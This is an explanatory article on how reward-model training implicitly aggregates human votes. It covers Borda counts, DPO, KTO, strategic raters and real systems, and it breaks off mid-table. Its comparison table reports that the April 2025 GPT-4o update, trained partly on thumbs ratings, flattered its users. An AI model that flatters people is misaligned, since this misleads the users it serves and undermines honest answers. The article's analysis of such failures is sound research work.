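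1. At the best fit, a small change in a response's score can't reduce the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this means that the share of comparisons the model expects the response to win, added up over all alternatives, equals the share it actually won. That sum is its Borda count.
2. The expected total depends on the response's own score through one increasing function, which is the same for every response. (To make it the same, each response also counts as tying with itself.)
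3. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

A tie counts as half a win for each side, which on average has the same effect as indifferent raters picking at random. So with two levels, Bradley-Terry training again reproduces the approval ranking, as long as the developer keeps the ties.

Dropping the ties can reverse the order. Here are 100 raters who approve or reject three responses:

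| Number of raters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | + | − | − |
| 40 | − | + | + |
| 9 | − | + | − |
| 1 | + | + | − |

X has 51 approvals, Y has 50 and Z has 40. X gets the highest score when the loss counts ties as half wins, but Y finishes 0.13 ahead of X when the loss leaves ties out. Y then beats Z by 10 to 0, because the loss no longer includes the 90 raters who considered them equal, while X beats Z by only 51 to 40.

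Another method is to make "tie" a third possible outcome in the model, as Roger Davidson did in his 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry. His fitting equations still count a tie as half a win for each side, so the order is the same as with half labels if every pair has equally many labels. But the gaps can differ. If 38 raters prefer A, 28 prefer B and 34 call it a tie, half labels give a gap of 0.20 and Davidson's model gives 0.31.

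### When comparisons reverse the net score

With three levels, the two formats can favour different responses. In the earlier example, three raters approve A and are neutral on B, while two reject A and approve B.

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 3 wins | 2 wins | A, by ln(3/2) = 0.41 |
| Squared error on votes, abstentions as 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Cross-entropy on cast votes | 0.41 | rises without limit | B |

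Three raters each prefer A by one grade, and two raters each prefer B by two grades. A wins 3 to 2 if each rater's preference counts once, but B wins 4 to 3 if the grade differences are added up.

A developer can keep the pairwise format and recover the net score by fitting the difference in grades with squared error. The average difference between A and B is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/5, or −0.2, which equals the gap between their average votes. When every rater has judged every response, these average differences are consistent with one set of scores, so no cycle can arise.

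As with net scores, this improves on the plain comparison only if the meaning of a grade doesn't depend on the other responses shown. Otherwise, the plain comparison is safer.

The running example shows a less drastic change. In the 100-rater profile with the majority cycle, the Borda counts are 1.03 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.97 for B. Bradley-Terry training therefore ranks C above B, although B has the higher net score. In the lined-up profile, which has the same totals, the training ranks B above C.

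### The choice of alternatives

A response's Borda count also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In the earlier example, three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. If A and B appear equally often, A gets the highest score when C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses, and B gets it when C makes up more. Generating extra paraphrases of C can therefore make B the winner even though no rater's ranking has changed.

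*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same dependence. DPO is a widely used method that skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It scores a response by the logarithm of how many times likelier that response has become since the start of training.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible answers as the options to rank and estimated scores for three political groups. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight put a different answer first. One question can't show how often this happens,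 but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for near-duplicates that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases of one answer therefore split roughly the weight of a single response. The developer has to choose how to measure closeness, and the guarantee holds only for that measure.

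Votes on single responses avoid the problem if scores are free and raters judge each response on its own merits.

### Pooling before, during or after training

In the methods described so far, the loss pools the votes. Conitzer and colleagues propose making aggregation an explicit step, an approach they call reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback.

In one version, a jury ranks the same set of responses, a voting rule combines the jurors' rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on that collective ranking. The same approach works for ballots. A developer could first compute net scores or apply a separate safety quota, and anyone could inspect the result before training starts.

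Pooling votes before computing the loss requires several votes on each response. If ten people vote on each response, 10,000 votes cover only 1,000 responses. Pooling inside the loss works with one vote per response, because the reward model can combine evidence from similar responses.

Pooling the votes before training may also discard information, as majority labels do. The developer can avoid this by training on the average vote instead. If the scores are unconstrained and the loss is squared error, this gives the same result as training on the individual votes.

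With one model for all responses, however, the number of votes matters. If a developer drops abstentions and adds up the loss over votes, C contributes 98 terms and B only 14, so the model fits C more closely. Pooling each response's votes first lets the developer give each response equal weight.

In another version, the developer trains the reward model before aggregating. The model learns to predict how a rater with given characteristics would rate a response. It then predicts ratings for a representative sample of the people the system will affect, and the developer's chosen rule combines these ratings into a reward. The developer can change the rule without collecting new votes or retraining the reward model. But most of the "votes" are now predictions, which may be least reliable for groups that supplied little data.

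Conitzer and colleagues also consider dropping the reward. The raters' predicted votes could instead select a winning response to use as a training example. They could also be used to choose among many candidate answers to each user request, but every answer would then take more computation.

### Losses for single thumbs

Ordinary users often rate a single response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without comparing it to another. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced an influential early method for such data, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists whose theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

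Like DPO, KTO trains the policy directly and derives a response's score from how much likelier the response has become. It compares this score with a reference point z, an estimate of the average score of the policy's own responses. The value of an example is

$$\lambda_D \, \sigma(c(s - z)) \text{ for a thumbs-up}, \qquad \lambda_U \, \sigma(c(z - s)) \text{ for a thumbs-down}$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), c controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs are weights for desirable and undesirable examples. Training maximises the average value.

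KTO's authors did not present it as a voting rule, but its formula implies one. If a response has a free score and z is fixed, its total value is a constant plus

$$(\lambda_D \times \text{approvals} - \lambda_U \times \text{rejections}) \times \sigma(c(s - z))$$

So training pushes the score up as far as it can if the weighted approvals exceed the weighted rejections, and down if they don't. With equal weights, this is simple majority rule. An abstention split into half an approval and half a rejection then has no effect, whereas under cross-entropy it pulls the score towards zero.

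The weights therefore set a quota. *KTO* recommends choosing them so that the weighted total of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of undesirable ones. The running example has 114 approvals and 78 rejections, a ratio of 1.46, so the recommendation allows equal weights. It also allows a weight of 0.68 per approval, which balances the totals. With equal weights, C goes up, with 52 against 46. With the lower weight for approvals, C goes down, with 36 against 46, because the quota rises from 50% to 59% of the verdicts. Correcting for unbalanced data can thus determine whether the model learns to give a response or avoid it.

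No policy can raise every score, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. The reference point also moves during training.

The experiments showed that single labels can work well. A model tuned with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, solved 53.5% of the problems in a school mathematics test, while one tuned with DPO solved 40.0%. When the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which halved the data, KTO reached 50.0%. On a test of general knowledge, all three models scored within one point of each other.

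These results provide little evidence about disagreement among people. The researchers created the single labels by splitting comparisons, on what they call the naive assumption that the preferred response is desirable and the other undesirable. They also suggest handling graded ratings by setting a threshold and giving more weight to extreme grades. If the threshold is the neutral grade, neutral votes would get little or no weight.

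Later methods have kept the format but changed the loss or the setting. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, a 2025 method that applies cross-entropy to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Reducing this loss also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the data contain no pairs. When the scores are unconstrained, minimizing cross-entropy gives the ratio rule again.

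The evidence on which shape is better is mixed. In the KTO paper, replacing σ with its logarithm, which turns the value into a form of cross-entropy, lowered the mathematics result from 53.5% to 42.5%.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds labels for a program's individual functions to the label for the whole program.

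### How one model can reverse a unanimous vote

All the rules above assume that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model uses one set of parameters for all responses, so raising one score changes others. Sharing parameters lets the model score text that no rater has seen, but it also breaks guarantees that hold when scores are independent.

The simplest case is a linear reward model, which describes each response by numerical features and scores it with a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that such a model can contradict even a single rater if its weights have a fixed overall size. Here is their example with numbers and labels added:

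| Response | Detail | Warmth | Rater's value (0.5 × detail + warmth) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers R to Q, but the fitted model scores Q higher. The fitted weights are about 1.00 for detail and 0.004 for warmth. P differs from Q and R about 70 times as much as Q and R differ from each other, so the loss is lowest when nearly all the available weight goes to detail.

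Disagreement among raters can keep the best weights finite without a fixed cap. If some raters prefer P to Q and others prefer Q to P, a larger gap between P and Q increases the loss on one group's votes.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, had already proved that this can reverse a unanimous preference. In their construction, one group ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, and a smaller group ranks them c, b, a. They choose the features so that the best fit uses only the first feature. They then add near-copies of the responses, including a copy of c that both groups prefer to c but that scores slightly lower on the first feature. The fitted model ranks this copy below c.

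The theorem covers cross-entropy and most other convex losses. It holds even if every rater's own preferences are linear and the developer has complete rankings from everyone. Fitted scores can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences that some linear model could represent. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but report that the theorem survives the correction.)

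One option is to replace the votes with majority labels. Ge and colleagues found losses on these labels that reproduce a consistent majority ranking whenever a linear model can represent it. But they also proved that no linear rule using only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimity, because such a rule can't distinguish a vote of 100 to 0 from one of 51 to 49.

Their solution builds the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining responses in order of majority wins and takes the first one that a linear model can place there without reversing any unanimous preference. This satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that each rater's ranking is linear, and it lacks the single loss function that makes reward models easy to train.

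### Restoring the guarantees

Using a larger model does not fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, even with only three raters, unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

For each model size, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a dataset on which the model fails, so their theorem doesn't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous votes on ordinary data. Their example for degree 2 uses eight responses, and the one for degree 10 uses 112. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

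They also look for data that prevent the failure. If the vectors of feature differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly and have equal length, a linear model trained with cross-entropy respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs missing from the data. This result also requires at least two raters to have different preferences. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary.

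A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a real dataset will only approximate even coverage.

Even under these ideal conditions, the loss can fail to follow majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a defect. If 51% of raters want one thing and 49% another, following every majority means adopting the first group's view completely, and a shift of two points would reverse the result. A loss that leads to a compromise between the two groups may be preferable.

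Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and ask how far a linear model is from satisfying the conditions. Sometimes no linear model can satisfy them. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear model can rank them in increasing or decreasing order, but it can never put the middle one first. Their general test is whether there are required preferences whose feature differences, multiplied by suitable positive weights, sum to zero. Here, "middle above low" gives +1 and "middle above high" gives −1, which sum to zero, so no linear model can satisfy both.

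Their method can add a correction to each response's linear score, but keeps the total correction small. The corrected scores must respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible after any cycles are broken. The corrections for unseen responses are unknown, so the final model uses only the linear scores. A second version of the method also penalizes each comparison that the linear scores get wrong.

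They tested it on data from experiments in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial used 500 topics and 768 features per statement.

| Comparisons reversed by the linear model | Bradley-Terry | Version with the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

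The improvement is large, but the researchers counted errors on the same comparisons they used for fitting. There were at most 3,000 of these, and a model with 768 adjustable weights can fit that many closely without ranking new statements well. Bradley-Terry training is also at a disadvantage because it fits vote shares, while the test counts only the direction of each comparison.

### Losses that imitate voting rules

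Another approach is to design the loss around the desired rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes a smooth loss for the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. In the example with three raters who rank A, B, C and two who rank B, C, A, the ranking A, B, C contradicts four votes and every other ranking contradicts at least five. The Kemeny rule therefore puts A first, while Bradley-Terry puts B first.

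For each vote, their loss is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

where Δ is the score of the rater's preferred response minus the score of the other one, and τ sets how sharp the curve is. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches 1 for each vote that the scores contradict and 0 for each vote they respect, so the total counts contradictions. An and colleagues prove that the best scores then give a Kemeny ranking, or the closest that the model can represent.

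The Kemeny loss is harder to train with than cross-entropy. If τ is 1 and a model is wrong about a pair by five points, the gradient on the scores is about 150 times as large under cross-entropy as under the Kemeny loss. Training with the Kemeny loss may therefore never correct a confident mistake. KTO has the same weakness because its value function has the same shape.

They also propose a loss for the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, but their proof covers only the direction of each separate pair. When the developer adds up this loss over all votes and makes the curve steep, it counts contradicted votes too, which is the Kemeny objective. The theorem therefore does not show that the loss implements the Copeland rule, despite its name.

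An and colleagues tested both losses on artificial preferences over five to nine options, with a free score for each option. The Kemeny loss came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did, but these tests don't show how it would perform in a full language model. A table in their paper lists Bradley-Terry as satisfying unanimity, which is true for the free scores they tested but not for the linear models that Ge and colleagues studied.

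Changing the loss does not help with majority cycles, because no set of scores can represent them. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, each response would have to score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the next, so A would have to score 2.08 higher than itself.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how this interacts with a model's features. Crude features don't distinguish some responses, so the model misses real preferences between them. Richer features reveal those preferences, but also any cycles among them. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss into a part due to missed preferences and a part due to cycles. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first part shrank and the second grew as they added features.

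The total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain why it rose when more were added, because a perfectly fitted model can ignore extra features and so never has a higher total loss. The rise must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting. Cruder features also don't resolve a cycle, since the raters still disagree in the same way and the model merely treats some responses as identical.

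## When raters vote or abstain for effect

Every rule and loss function so far treats votes as sincere. But a rater who cares about the result and knows how the developer counts votes may get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. Paid raters often have little stake in how a model behaves. Activists, companies and regular users may have more, and they could also coordinate their votes on Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes added to posts.

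### Strategy-proof rules

An aggregation rule is *strategy-proof* if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, however the others vote. Simple majority is strategy-proof when there are two responses, because voting for the response you like less can only help it win.

With three or more responses, strategy-proofness is very hard to get. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the central result in the 1970s, and Brams and Fishburn state it in a 2002 handbook chapter on voting procedures. If a rule accepts any rankings from the voters, always picks a single winner, and allows at least three responses to win, it is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator gets their favourite by being honest and nobody else's vote matters.

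*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard reward training can also give raters a reason to misreport, because it implicitly uses a Borda count. In the earlier example, three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B wins with a Borda count of 1.4 to A's 1.2. If two of the three raters who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's count falls to 1.0 and A wins.

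As with Arrow's theorem, a domain restriction can help. Suppose a rater has dichotomous preferences, meaning they consider each response either good or bad. Under net score, the honest ballot approves every good response and rejects every bad one, and no other ballot can serve this rater better. Any other ballot fails to approve some good response or fails to reject some bad one. Changing the vote on a good response to an approval can only help that response win, and changing the vote on a bad response to a rejection can only make it lose to a response that is no worse.

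Brams and Fishburn report a similar result for approval voting. They consider rules under which voters name some number of candidates and the candidate named most often wins. Approval voting is the only one of these rules that is strategy-proof for all dichotomous preferences, and none of them is strategy-proof for voters with three or more levels of preference.

Net score also loses the property with three levels. Suppose a rater likes A, is neutral about B and dislikes C. The table shows two situations in which this rater gains by giving up the neutral vote:

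| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1:** net scores from the other raters | 2 | 5 | 6 | |
| After an honest ballot (+, 0, −) | 3 | 5 | 5 | B and C tie |
| After approving B instead | 3 | 6 | 5 | B |
| **Situation 2:** net scores from the other raters | 5 | 6 | 2 | |
| After an honest ballot (+, 0, −) | 6 | 6 | 1 | A and B tie |
| After rejecting B instead | 6 | 5 | 1 | A |

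In situation 1, A has no chance of winning, so the rater supports B to stop C. In situation 2, C has no chance of winning, so the rater opposes B to help A.

### Is a neutral vote ever rational?

Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, compared approval voting with net score and concluded that no voter who could decide the result would abstain on any candidate under net score. Alcantud and Laruelle call this conclusion controversial and describe it as saying that abstaining is a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other vote is never worse and sometimes better.

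The claim is right for a rater who likes some responses and is neutral about the others. Rejecting the others doubles the rater's influence and can't backfire, since the rater doesn't care which of them loses.

That claim is too strong for a rater with three levels. In the table, approving B would backfire in situation 2, and rejecting B would backfire in situation 1. A neutral vote can even be the best choice. Suppose the rater knows that the other raters' net scores for A, B and C are either 5, 5 and 0 or 0, 5 and 5. The honest ballot makes A win in the first case and B in the second. Approving B would turn A's win into a tie with B, and rejecting B would turn B's win into a tie with C. No other ballot does as well in both cases, so none dominates the honest one.

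In a large pool, however, raters rarely know the margins this precisely. If a tie is about as likely as a lead of one point either way, a second point of support for B is worth about as much as the first, so a rater who gains by raising B from −1 to 0 also gains by raising it to +1. Brams and Fishburn describe a rule of thumb for approval voting in large electorates, to approve every candidate who is better than the average of all candidates. Under net score, the equivalent is to reject the rest as well. If A is worth 10 to a rater and C is worth 0, the rater should approve B if it is worth 6 and reject it if it is worth 4.

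If no rater abstains, the option to abstain has no effect on the ranking. With 100 raters, the net score is then twice the number of approvals minus 100, so it ranks responses in the same order as approval voting. Felsenthal reaches the same conclusion about the two systems.

The main reply to Felsenthal is that real voters used the middle grade in the French field experiments of 2012 and 2017, perhaps to avoid giving a random or false opinion. The 2017 experiment is the better evidence, because voters could give the middle grade only by ticking it. Baujard and colleagues conclude that voters use intermediate grades, contrary to the theory.

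But neither experiment affected who became president, so exaggerating gained the voters nothing. Baujard and colleagues asked participants in 2012 to treat the experimental ballot like a real one, but acknowledge that they can't prove people did. A rater whose votes will change a product may behave more strategically.

A mixture of honest and strategic raters is worse than a pool in which everyone exaggerates. Suppose 60 raters like A and are neutral about B, while 40 like B and are neutral about A. If all vote honestly, A wins by 60 to 40. If only the 40 exaggerate, by rejecting A instead of staying neutral, A's net score falls to 20 and B wins with 40. If the 60 also reject B, A wins again, by 20 to −20. Baujard and colleagues raise this problem about longer scales, where people who use the extremes have more weight than those who express moderate views.

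A developer could limit the damage by offering only approval and rejection, but would then lose the information in honest neutral votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* instead lists three-way labels among the possible defences against manipulation, because they reveal more about how raters differ. Three-way labels seem safer when raters have little to gain from the result. Raters can also abstain strategically under a quorum, because an extra rejection can help a response pass by meeting the quorum.

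### When less informed raters should abstain

Felsenthal's voters want different things. If raters all want the same thing but some know more than others, abstaining can be the best choice even when voting takes no effort.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) explains why a rater might abstain for effect. Suppose a novice and an expert both want a response to pass only if it is correct. The expert always knows whether it is, while the novice thinks there is a 60% chance. If they disagree, a coin toss decides.

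If the novice abstains, the expert decides and the result is always right. If the novice approves, the vote affects the result only when the response is wrong, because the expert also approves correct responses. When the response is wrong, the expert's rejection cancels the novice's approval, and the coin toss gives the wrong result half the time. Approving therefore raises the chance of an error from 0 to 20%, even though the novice's belief is reasonable.

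An expert who is sometimes wrong makes the decision harder. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time, two novices are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent:

| Who votes | Chance of the right result |
|---|---|
| Only the expert | 95% |
| The expert and one novice | 77.5% |
| The expert and both novices | 81.6% |

Both novices should abstain, but only if each expects the other to do so. A novice who expects the other to vote should vote too, because the group is then right 81.6% of the time instead of 77.5%. A majority of 100 such novices would be right about 98% of the time, so the result would get worse if they all deferred to a single expert.

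Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also includes partisans, who vote for one side whatever the facts. Some uninformed voters vote to offset the partisans, and the rest abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that a large election almost always produces the result that fully informed voters would have chosen, even if many people abstain.

If the 86 raters who abstained on response B did so for this reason, the developer should drop their abstentions and trust the 14 verdicts more than verdicts from 14 randomly chosen raters. A developer who weights votes by accuracy has less need for novices to abstain. With the log-odds weights from earlier, the two novices have a combined weight of 0.81 against the expert's 2.94, so the result is right 95% of the time even if everyone votes. But weighting requires the developer to know each rater's accuracy, while abstention relies on raters knowing when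 they are unsure.

### Paying raters to skip

Paid raters may not share the developer's goal, and a flat fee per answer gives them a reason to guess. In *Double or Nothing*, Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou (2015) designed a payment scheme that makes it worthwhile for raters to skip a question when they are unsure.

The developer hides some test questions with known answers among the others and chooses a confidence threshold T. Each rater starts with a base payment. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies the payment by 1/T, each skipped test question leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer to a test question reduces it to zero. For questions with several possible answers, T might be 50%, so each correct answer doubles the payment. With two possible answers, T must be higher, since a rater can always be at least 50% confident in one of them.

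Here is an example with a threshold of 75%, a base payment of 27 cents and three test questions:

| Test questions | Payment |
|---|---|
| Three correct | 64 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 48 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 36 cents |
| All skipped | 27 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

A rater who expects to get the first two right can earn 48 cents by skipping the third or try for 64 by answering it. Answering pays more on average only if the rater is more than 75% confident. The rater doesn't know which questions are tests, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

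Under Shah and Zhou's payment rule, a rater who answers even one test question wrong earns nothing. They proved that it is the only rule that makes it optimal to answer exactly when confidence exceeds the threshold and also meets a mild requirement they call "no free lunch": a rater who attempts some test questions and gets all of them wrong should earn nothing. The proof assumes that raters maximise their average payment. Cautious raters will skip more questions than they should, since even someone who is 90% sure of each of three answers has a 27% chance of earning nothing.

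In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly while the cost stayed the same or fell. Part of this drop is expected if people skip the questions they would most often get wrong. Those questions then get fewer votes, and the developer may need to send them to experts.

The method works only where an answer key exists. On a question of taste, it would pay raters to guess what the developer thinks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older *peer-prediction* methods for subjective questions, which base payment on other people's reports instead of a known answer. The simplest version pays two raters if they agree. That may discourage careless answers, but it also gives a rater with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it.

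### Why a median resists exaggeration

A developer can also choose a rule that makes exaggeration useless, such as taking the median. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. The average is 5, but the first rater can lower it to 4, closer to their real opinion, by reporting 0. The median is 6 whatever the first rater reports, because the other two agree.

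With any odd number of raters, the median is strategy-proof for raters whose only goal is to bring it closer to their honest rating, even if the others disagree. If a rater's honest rating is below the median, reporting a lower one leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a higher one can only move it further away.

If raters care about which response wins, the median loses this protection. Suppose each response gets the median of three ratings and the higher median wins:

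| | Other two raters | Third rater's honest rating | Median | Median if the third rater gives B a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 and 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The third rater prefers A, but if everyone rates honestly, B wins with a median of 6 to A's 5. If the third rater gives B a 0 instead, B's median falls to 3 and A wins. The median is therefore better suited to deciding one quantity, such as how blunt a model should be, than to choosing among several responses.

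### Strategy-proof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to change what a model does. In its setup, each rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features. The developer estimates every rater's weights from pairwise comparisons and wants the policy with the highest average value to the raters.

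They first showed that two existing methods for diverse raters are open to manipulation. One maximises the raters' total value and the other maximises the value to the worst-off rater. Here is their example for total value, with labels added. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth:

| | Detail | Warmth | True total value | Total after rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
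| Response Q | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the method picks P, which is worth 0.5 to rater 1. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the two raters' weights on warmth cancel and the method picks Q, which is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2.

A single rater can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose 99 of 100 raters care mildly about accuracy, and response P is accurate while Q is not. The last rater likes Q very slightly for some other reason. Q also has plenty of a feature that nobody cares about, such as rhyme. If the last rater claims to care intensely about rhyme, the method may choose Q, which is worthless to the other 99. This works only if the last rater can claim a preference as strong as those of the other 99 combined. Capping each rater's total weight would not prevent this if the honest raters were far below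 the cap, but scaling everyone's weights to the same size would.

Preventing manipulation completely can also greatly reduce the average value of the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average value, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance. If one rater dictates the result, the method may pick a response that only that rater likes over one that the rater likes almost as much and everyone else loves.

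Their proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the rater reported.
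3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The method also assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth. The choice between more and less of each feature can then be made separately, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating a weight that already has the right sign. A small incentive to lie remains because the developer only has estimates. The upper bound on this incentive is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

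Ignoring constants and how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the loss in average value is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. The two are equal when n is k³, which for 100 raters means a million comparisons each. This is only an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer in practice, but the guarantee says little about pools where each rater labels a few hundred pairs.

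The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the pool grows, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3. The average weight is −0.6, but the median is 1 however many raters there are, so the method makes the model as warm as possible.

The theorem can also be avoided if the model only ever chooses between two answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate votes on each such choice are strategy-proof, provided that an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A rater's total value is the sum of the values from each choice, and a false vote affects only the choice it is cast on, where it can't help the rater.

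Ordinary pooled training approaches such a rule if raters always pick the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. The model then gives each answer, on average, about as often as raters chose it. Real raters waver between answers they like almost equally, so a rater could gain influence by always picking the one they slightly prefer. This is consistent with the Borda example, because there the developer picked the highest-scoring of three responses.

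One special case is *random dictatorship*, which answers each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. It ignores how much people care. If 99 raters mildly prefer one answer and one rater would suffer badly from it, the model still gives the majority's answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from this has no upper limit. In their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible value, because no such extreme conflicts arose.

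## Three systems in use and how to audit them

Three public systems show how organisations have combined such votes. In one, members of the public voted on rules for a chatbot. In another, users of a social network rate fact-checking notes, and AI note writers now learn from the ratings. In the third, thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users became part of a model's reward.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Community Notes | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
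|---|---|---|---|
| What can raters say? | Agree, disagree or pass | Helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| What does silence mean? | A pass counts against a statement; an unseen statement is a missing vote | A missing vote | Undisclosed |
| Which rule counts the votes? | Agreement rates of opinion groups, multiplied together | A fitted score for support that viewpoint does not explain | A reward added to other rewards, with undisclosed weight |
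| What do developers train? | A chatbot, on the winning rules | AI note writers | The chatbot itself |
| What went wrong? | Nobody measured whether the model follows the rules | Most notes stay unpublished, and a minority casts most ratings | The model flattered its users |

### Public votes on a chatbot's rules

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The two organizations used Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to the votes.

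The 1,002 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants answered "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" to statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

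Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements. They also removed rules that this kind of training could not implement, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. Even if every vote fell on the 275 survivors, the average participant voted on only 14% of them. (The published totals don't quite fit together. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 divided by 1,002 is 38, and their two opinion groups add up to 1,094 people.)

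Polis finds opinion groups by placing people who vote alike close together on a map and dividing the map into clusters. Here it found one group of 708 and one of 386. The researchers then ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

P is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and the formula multiplies these probabilities across groups. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is 0 however popular the statement is elsewhere. Statements needed a score of about 0.723. Here are three invented ones:

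| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% agree, 14% disagree | 86% agree, 14% disagree | 86% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 97% agree, 3% disagree | 70% agree, 30% disagree | 87% | 0.68 |
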